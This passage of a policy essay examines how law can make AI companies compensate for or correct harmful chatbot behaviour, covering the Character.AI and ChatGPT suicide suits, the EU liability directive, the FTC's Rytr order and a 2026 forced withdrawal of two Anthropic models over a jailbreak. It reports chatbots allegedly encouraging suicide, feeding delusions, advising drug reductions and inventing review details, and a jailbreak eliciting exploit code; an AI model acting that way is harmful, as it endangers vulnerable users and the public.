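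*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test of this approach. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. Garcia sued that October, alleging, among other things, that the app imitated human relationships and didn't check users' ages properly.

On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the case to continue. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The distinction between design and ideas is useful for a missing age check but harder to apply to sycophancy, a design feature that users encounter only in what the model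 writes.

The ruling didn't establish that the app was defective, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character.AI and Google in January 2026, before any trial, and the terms are not public. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. No court had ordered this, and the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason, since politicians and regulators were also pressing the company.

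### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, who was 16. He had started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. His parents allege that ChatGPT later encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him instructions. Their complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, includes claims for defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

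Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update. The rollback therefore probably restored the version he had been using. It undid the update's changes, but the Raines say the earlier version was already dangerous.

They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. To show that a safer design was possible, they point out that ChatGPT already blocked requests for copyrighted material, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. This is a good argument against a company that says it can't block anything reliably. But wrongly blocking a request for song lyrics does little harm, while someone in a crisis may take a sudden end to the conversation as a rejection. A safer design would need to stop harmful answers and still help the person reach someone.

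Besides money, the Raines asked the court to order changes to ChatGPT, including age checks, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide, refusals that nobody can get around, alerts to parents, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. An auditor could easily confirm that parental controls exist, but no developer can promise refusals that nobody can get around, so ordering them would repeat the mistake of China's draft rule. The court could instead set a maximum failure rate on realistic conversations, including long ones, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation continues.

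OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and by January 2026 it was using software in most markets to estimate which users were under 18. So the Raines got at least part of what they wanted before any court ruled on their claims.

More suits followed the Raines'. On 3 February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) brought 12 suits together, including theirs, and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported this, and the Raines opposed it. The lawyers who requested it listed the features they considered defective, including ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, its human mannerisms, its sycophancy and its efforts to keep a conversation going. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the suits share the claim that GPT-4o itself is defective.

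| Suit | Allegation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raine and the other coordinated California cases | ChatGPT made people dependent and encouraged suicide, self-harm or delusions | The judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August |
| Federal case about a man who killed his mother and himself | ChatGPT played a role in both deaths | The judge refused in April to dismiss or pause it |
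| Three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University | ChatGPT encouraged the gunman or helped him plan | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss them |
| Suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy | ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure drug | Her parents sued in October |
| Suits by nine states | OpenAI made false claims about safety and misused children's data | Florida sued in June and eight other states in October |

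A San Francisco judge has approved the lead lawyers for the ChatGPT product liability cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). A federal judge let the murder-suicide suit continue, partly because the state cases wouldn't resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That ruling doesn't establish that ChatGPT is defective. McGuireWoods, a law firm, expects the first jury verdicts to set important precedents for the remaining cases.

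The epilepsy case shows what product liability could add to the FDA's rules. The parents say that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The FDA would ask whether OpenAI intended ChatGPT as a medical device, whereas a court hearing a design-defect claim could ask whether OpenAI should have foreseen such a request and built the product to handle it safely.

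The states' suits depend less on whether ChatGPT is a product, because they mainly allege that OpenAI told the public the chatbot was safe when it wasn't. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims in parallel. If several states win, OpenAI could face different orders about the same model.

### The company's defences

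OpenAI answered the Raines' suit in November 2025, arguing that Adam's death resulted from misuse or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

The argument about misuse seems weak for this kind of harm. Under California law, a company generally remains responsible for misuse it could reasonably foresee. OpenAI wrote in its account of the April update that it tests how its models answer questions about suicide before release, so it clearly expected such questions. The breach of terms matters more if Adam deliberately got around the safeguards, but a company can foresee that too.

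The 100 referrals to help are better evidence for OpenAI because they bear on whether ChatGPT caused the death, but they don't show that the product was safe. If a chatbot gives good advice 100 times and then helps with a suicide plan once, the last answer may matter most. To decide that, a jury would have to read the conversations in order rather than rely on an average.

In the Florida shooting cases, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). One victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI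 In Shooting Suit*).

The defence about factual information is persuasive when the user asks an ordinary question, such as when a building is busiest, and gives no sign of a violent plan. If it failed there, almost any source of information could be liable for a crime. The defence is much less persuasive if the user has revealed the plan and the chatbot keeps helping. The outcome should therefore depend heavily on the content of each conversation.

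National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) observes that the usual tests for a defective design are hard to apply when no specific piece of code produced the harmful output. That is one reason plaintiffs concentrate on features they can identify, such as memory or a missing cut-off. They may also be able to compare versions. If another model of similar usefulness gives far fewer harmful answers in the same conversations, that would be good evidence that a safer design was feasible.

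### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, has settled some of these questions. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software and AI systems. An injured person must still show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

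A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Foreseeable use includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances. A company can't use its terms of service to exclude its liability to an injured person.

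Under the older rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. The new directive removes that defence if the defect was within the maker's control and came from software, an update or a missing safety update. Suppose a company learns that its chatbot tells people with epilepsy to reduce their medicine, could correct this within days, and does nothing. If someone follows the advice six months later and is injured, the company can't defend itself by showing that nobody could have found the fault at release.

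The directive makes the company pay if a missing update injures someone, but it doesn't itself require anyone to supply updates. The rule also has little effect on open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and the directive exempts free software developed outside any commercial activity.

The directive may help claimants prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Someone harmed by a chatbot could therefore win without explaining which weights produced the answer.

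The new directive may not cover harmful advice from a chatbot, which could be a large gap. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a bad health tip didn't make a newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader was injured. A recital in the new directive similarly excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, and a chatbot company may argue that its model's advice is also only information. A harmful answer is probably better seen as the software's behaviour, unlike a column that a person wrote and a newspaper merely printed, but courts will have to decide.

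The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and loss of property or data. A fake nude could lead to a claim if it made the classmate ill, but humiliation alone probably wouldn't be enough. Discrimination by a hiring tool isn't enough by itself either.

### Paying for harm or being ordered to correct it

Compensation and an order to correct differ on each of the six points that a correction duty has to settle.

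| Point | Compensation | Order to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone suffers an injury and sues | A harmful output, a failure rate or a regulator's finding, possibly before anyone suffers an injury |
| Same defect | Each claimant has to link a defect to their own injury | The order has to define a family of outputs |
| Deadline | A time limit for suing, but none for repairing the product | A date for the repair |
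| Method, result or process | The company may change anything or nothing | The order specifies at least one of them |
| Proof | Evidence about the version that caused the injury | Tests of the corrected version |
| A fix that fails | More injured people can sue | A further order, a fine or withdrawal |

Compensation has an advantage for harms that are hard to count, because a jury can read one person's conversations and decide whether the product failed that person without estimating how often it fails everyone else. Lawsuits can also reveal internal tests and warnings that a company would rather keep private. Chambers points out that even a defendant who eventually wins may first have to disclose a great deal about its design decisions and risk assessments. A settlement can end that process before the public sees any of this information.

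The threat of paying compensation also encourages companies to repair faults, but often too weakly. Suppose a fault seriously injures ten people a year, and each injury would justify €2 million in compensation. If only two of the ten sue and win, the company pays €4 million a year. A repair that costs €10 million a year would prevent €20 million of harm, but the company would save money by leaving the fault alone. Punitive damages, bad publicity and correction orders can change that calculation.

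Liability can discourage repairs too, if a plaintiff can use the repair to show that the old version was defective. US federal courts generally don't allow this, but California's courts do in strict-liability cases. The EU directive takes a middle position, under which a better version doesn't by itself make the earlier one defective. That is a sensible rule for AI because companies release new versions so often, and because claimants can still use other evidence about the old model.

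A court can sometimes order a company to make a change as well as pay compensation. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI anonymously, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Her complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes claims for defective design and failure to warn. Within days a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

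The judge could act that fast because the order concerned one account, which OpenAI had already suspended, and anyone at the company could check that it stayed locked. The order did not change how ChatGPT responds to other people with delusions, and the man could perhaps have opened another account. An order to correct the model would have protected more people, but a judge could hardly have drafted one in a few days.

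## The arguments for regulating by purpose, by behaviour or by company conduct

The laws and lawsuits described so far reflect four views about what AI law should regulate: what people use AI for, what AI systems do, how companies manage risk, or how the largest developers behave. Few people hold only one of these views, but the choice among them affects whether anyone has to correct a harmful output, and who.

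### Regulating uses

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, argues that the maker of a general tool can't prevent every misuse of it. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Howard compares AI models to web browsers, calculators and word processors. If the law makes the creators of such tools liable for misuse, he expects that only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to create them. He thinks lawmakers should instead regulate how people use AI in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

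Howard's argument is a good one against requiring that a harmful output never recur, as China's draft rule did. It is weaker against a duty to correct, because some developers can change a model after release. OpenAI replaced a faulty version of GPT-4o in about a day, whereas a calculator's maker can do nothabout the calculators it has already sold. A language model can also compose a threatening letter itself, while a word processor only records what someone types. The argument is most persuasive for small developers, who can't afford much legal advice, and for open-weight models, whose makers can do little after release.

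*To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) argues that the duties should fall on the company that builds a model into a product, because that company knows what the product is for. The same language model might search legal documents, write advertisements or grade essays, and good design can't guarantee that it will do all of these accurately and fairly. But a company that can use a model only through a programming interface can't examine it properly, and has to pay for every test. Engler would therefore require developers who sell models for high-risk uses to hand over the model itself, with documentation of its data and training. The customer could then test and alter its own copy, and would take full responsibility for the result.

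Engler's proposal would help with the biased hiring tool. Under the EU's AI Act, an employer can become responsible for correcting a model it can't change, but it could fine-tune its own copy. However, handing out copies would recreate the main problem with open-weight models on a smaller scale, because a developer that later found a fault would have to persuade every customer to install the corrected version. Waymo updated its whole fleet in under two weeks because it controlled every copy of the software.

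Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, object to putting all the duties on any one company. Developers know how their models tend to fail, but not how customers will use them. The companies that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable, and the final users may not know about its limitations. A law that makes one of them responsible for everything therefore makes it liable for things it can't know about or control. Microsoft helped fund this research, but the paper's conclusion would make developers bear some of the responsibility rather than protect them from it.

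Supporters of regulating by use could reply that a law can start from the use and still divide duties among several companies, as the AI Act roughly does for high-risk systems. The approach helps much less when the harm involves no high-risk use and no business customer. Engler accepts that the proposal does nothing about deepfake pornography or harassment, and that moving models around probably makes these harms slightly worse. Engler would leave them mostly to content moderation and laws on online platforms, which works badly when the platform also makes the tool, as with X and Grok.

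### Regulating behaviour

The argument for regulating behaviour is that providers write the documents that determine their products' purpose, but the harm to other people doesn't depend on those documents. If someone uses a photo editor to make a fake nude of a classmate, the classmate is harmed just as much if the company sold the editor for holiday pictures. Generation Patient made a similar argument to the FDA about chatbots. Coglianese and Crum suggest that as models become more versatile, regulating them may look less like regulating products and more like regulating the behaviour of people and organisations.

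Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, opposes judging AI by its outputs and their effects. The general knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor can also help a dangerous criminal. In a liability case, a company gets no credit for the people its system has helped. Each group that AI affects will ask for a restriction on the harm it knows about, and nobody will add up what is lost through all the restrictions. Leicht would rather regulate the inputs, such as the companies that build models and the control of computing power, even if that means accepting some preventable harm.

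A duty measured only by harmful outputs does have this flaw. But China's standard also limits how often a model may refuse harmless questions, and the FDA is considering tests that would penalise too much caution. A regulator can therefore measure at least the most direct drawback of a correction. The size of the trade-off also depends on the fault. Removing a model's knowledge of chemistry would make it a worse tutor, but stopping a photo editor from undressing people would not make it worse at brightening their pictures.

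Leicht also points out that some harms come from many products together. If smartphones have damaged teenagers' mental health, regulators could not have prevented this by assessing each phone or app before its release. A correction duty can't do much about such harms because there may be no single output to correct. Leicht also worries that autonomous agents will break the link between a company's decisions and the results, but this problem seems more manageable. Waymo's cars drive themselves, and NHTSA still knows which company has to repair them. Responsibility would be harder to assign for an agent that takes vague instructions from several people.

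Regulating behaviour can also mean acting only after a tool has hurt someone. A regulator can avoid this by acting on what tests show a system can do, but then it has to distinguish a faulty tool from one that a dishonest customer could misuse. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took both sides of this argument in one case.

### The order against Rytr

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant. In September 2024 the FTC brought a complaint about the assistant's "Testimonial & Review" feature, alleging that it generated false and deceptive reviews, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A user could enter a few words and receive a detailed review with specifics the user had never supplied. The FTC said some subscribers had generated hundreds of reviews, and in some cases tens of thousands. Rytr settled, and the order banned it from offering a service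 for writing reviews.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, had become chairman by 22 December 2025, when the FTC set the order aside. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cited the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which required the agency to review its earlier orders. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the agency concluded that the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation of the law, and that the original order burdened innovation without benefiting consumers.

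Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports the FTC's main argument, that the law doesn't let it condemn a technology merely because someone might misuse it. The argument has some merit, since honest customers may want help writing a review, and a draft deceives nobody until someone publishes it. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* interprets the reversal as a sign that the FTC will want evidence of harm to consumers before it calls a practice unfair, particularly when a product has both lawful and unlawful uses.

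But the complaint was also about Rytr's own software, which invented the details. If someone types that a vacuum cleaner is good and gets a paragraph about how well it picks up dog hair, the false statement comes from the tool, even if the customer is honest but careless.

The FTC could have chosen a remedy between banning the feature and leaving it alone, by defining the defect as product details that the user didn't provide and setting a maximum failure rate. A tester would have given the feature a few facts about a product, then checked whether the draft contained any others. Honest customers would have kept a useful tool, while anyone who wanted false details in a draft would have had to supply them.

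The reversal came only 15 months after the complaint. A company is unlikely to spend much on correcting a fault if it expects the next commissioners to decide that the fault was never illegal. A duty that Congress wrote into law would be harder to undo.

### Regulating how companies manage risk

Coglianese and Crum argue for process rules because people know little in advance about how a general model will be used. They compare AI to knives, which surgeons, cooks and campers all use. No single rule makes knives safe, so airports ban them from cabins, hospitals count them after operations, and youth camps set age limits. A regulator can't write a separate rule for every use of a model, but the developer can observe many of those uses and is in a better position to look for problems.

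One proposal for regulating company conduct would require developers to plan for risks, act on the plan, check the results and repeat the process. Government inspectors or outside auditors would examine the plans, and regulators could order an emergency audit after learning of a dangerous defect. Developers would also need a way for users to report problems, because users have found many notable flaws that the companies missed.

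The main objection is that a company may write itself an easy plan. ARI, a US advocacy group, complains that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It adds that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. Coglianese and Crum share part of this concern, warning that managers may make less effort once regulators stop paying attention.

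Even a company that follows its process can miss a fault, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's sycophancy, which none of its tests measured. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had followed its usual procedure might have approved the release.

Defenders of process rules can reply that OpenAI then added a test for sycophancy, and that a law could require every company to learn from its failures like this. That is an advantage over a fixed list of tests. Coglianese and Crum also expect regulators to combine process rules with other kinds where they can. Once someone has found and defined a fault, a regulator knows what to look for, so it can require a measurable result for that fault and leave the search for unknown faults to the company's process.

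### Regulating the largest developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that a law on the most advanced AI should apply to companies rather than to particular models or uses. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop the most advanced AI.

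One of their reasons is that definitions based on a model's properties go out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many leading models at coding but would almost certainly have been below the limit. Some dangers also don't depend on a model's properties, such as a company's failure to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies.

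Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulating uses would burden far too many businesses. HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered in early 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI that affects decisions about jobs, loans and other services. They argue that the bill defined a decision so broadly that a business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

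They also compare AI developers to banks. Drug regulators approve individual products, and a drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it is made. Financial regulators often supervise whole companies, because a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. A hosted chatbot is more like the bank's product, since its developer can make it better or worse at any time. This is a good reason to supervise developers continuously instead of approving each model once.

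The approach can't cover the smaller companies behind many ordinary harms. A nudification website with a turnover of €1 million falls far below the threshold, and Rytr and the developers of Alien Chat presumably did too. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal concerns new risks from the most advanced systems, such as help with biological weapons, and they accept that other uses of AI may need other laws.

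A more direct objection is that spending may not remain a good guide to danger. Caputo (2025) warned that rules aimed at the largest companies depend on progress coming mainly from pretraining, the expensive first stage of training, and that there was increasing evidence that this was ending. Companies could also manipulate their accounts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls for standards that prevent this without discouraging companies from reducing risks. If safety testing counted towards the $1 billion limit, for example, a company just below it could stay there by testing less.

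Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading companies change much more slowly than their models, and that legislators can follow changes in the companies more easily. This is convincing for companies such as OpenAI and Google, which will exceed any plausible threshold for years, but less so for a new company that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

The proposal deliberately leaves open what the covered companies would have to do. It could therefore determine which companies have a duty to correct defects, but lawmakers would still have to decide what triggers that duty, what counts as the same defect and how a company proves that it has corrected it.

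### Proposals for the correction itself

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a plan for companies that discover dangerous behaviour in an advanced model after release. A company could restrict certain users, limit how much anyone can use the model, switch off particular features, or withdraw the model. To prepare, it would keep control of the model, train a response team and tell business customers in advance that it may reduce or end their access.

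This range of options is useful because a regulator that can only choose between full access and a complete ban will probably act too late or restrict too much. The preparation also makes a quick withdrawal less damaging, since customers who expect it can arrange a substitute. But the framework is for rare and severe dangers, and it doesn't set how low a model's failure rate must be before the company restores access.

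A developer can't correct a fault it doesn't know about. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, with details such as the system's version and how to reproduce the problem. It also proposes legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith, and a centre to pass each report to every company it might concern. The centre could help a great deal with image editors, because a prompt that produces a fake nude in one company's tool may work in others. However, a company could still ignore the reports it receives.

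California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in 2026 and creates legal duties (Koonin, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the law doesn't directly require them to fix the model.

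SB 53 comes closest to a correction duty in its rules for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a safety framework that includes how they respond to critical incidents, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million each time they violate it. A company that promises to repair a dangerous model within 30 days would therefore be legally bound to try, but it can also promise something much vaguer.

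SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. The definition mainly covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries after a company loses control of a model or someone steals its weights, and models that dangerously deceive their developers. A fake nude or a false claim that someone was convicted of murder wouldn't count, so the law doesn't even require companies to report it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

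In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without using any law written for AI. Both have the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
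| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The government's order arrives, and Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. The order used export controls to ban access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

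Anthropic believed the reason was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used it to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that a narrow flaw like this didn't justify recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It wrote that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to every company. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also believed the technique could elicit similar abilities from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls.

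Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, but it gave specific evidence. It tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. According to the company, government researchers who tested both the old and new safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Between the order and the models' return, Anthropic trained its new filter against the reported technique. It also made several promises to the government, including earlier access to test powerful models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Outsiders can't tell how much the new filter and the promises each contributed to the decision. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

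Judged as a correction duty, the episode was fast, but its requirements were poorly defined. A single report triggered the withdrawal, and the government published no description of the defect, no deadline for a repair and no test that the repaired product had to pass. The new filter's success rate of over 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, so it is weak evidence of how well the filter handles new techniques. A rapid withdrawal can be reasonable when the danger is severe and the facts are uncertain, but the company should then know what it has to prove before its product can return.

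Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what people can already do with other tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same.

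That comparison makes sense for software vulnerabilities, where blocking one model achieves little if an attacker can use another, but it shouldn't become a general rule for corrections. A company whose photo editor makes a fake nude image of someone's classmate isn't excused because other editors do the same.

Critics worried more about the government's power than about this flaw. An executive order of 2 June had said that its section on advanced models did not authorise mandatory licensing, and the government forced the withdrawal ten days later. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the government reportedly approved a broad launch on 8 July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement an involuntary system of licensing or preapproval. The Center for American Progress,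 a think tank with very different politics, made the same criticism in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the government still hadn't published its framework for these models, so the public didn't know which ones it covered.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. These safeguards would make it harder for a president to withdraw a model for political reasons. Congress could also require the government to state, within days of a withdrawal, which fault the company must correct and how officials will test the repair.
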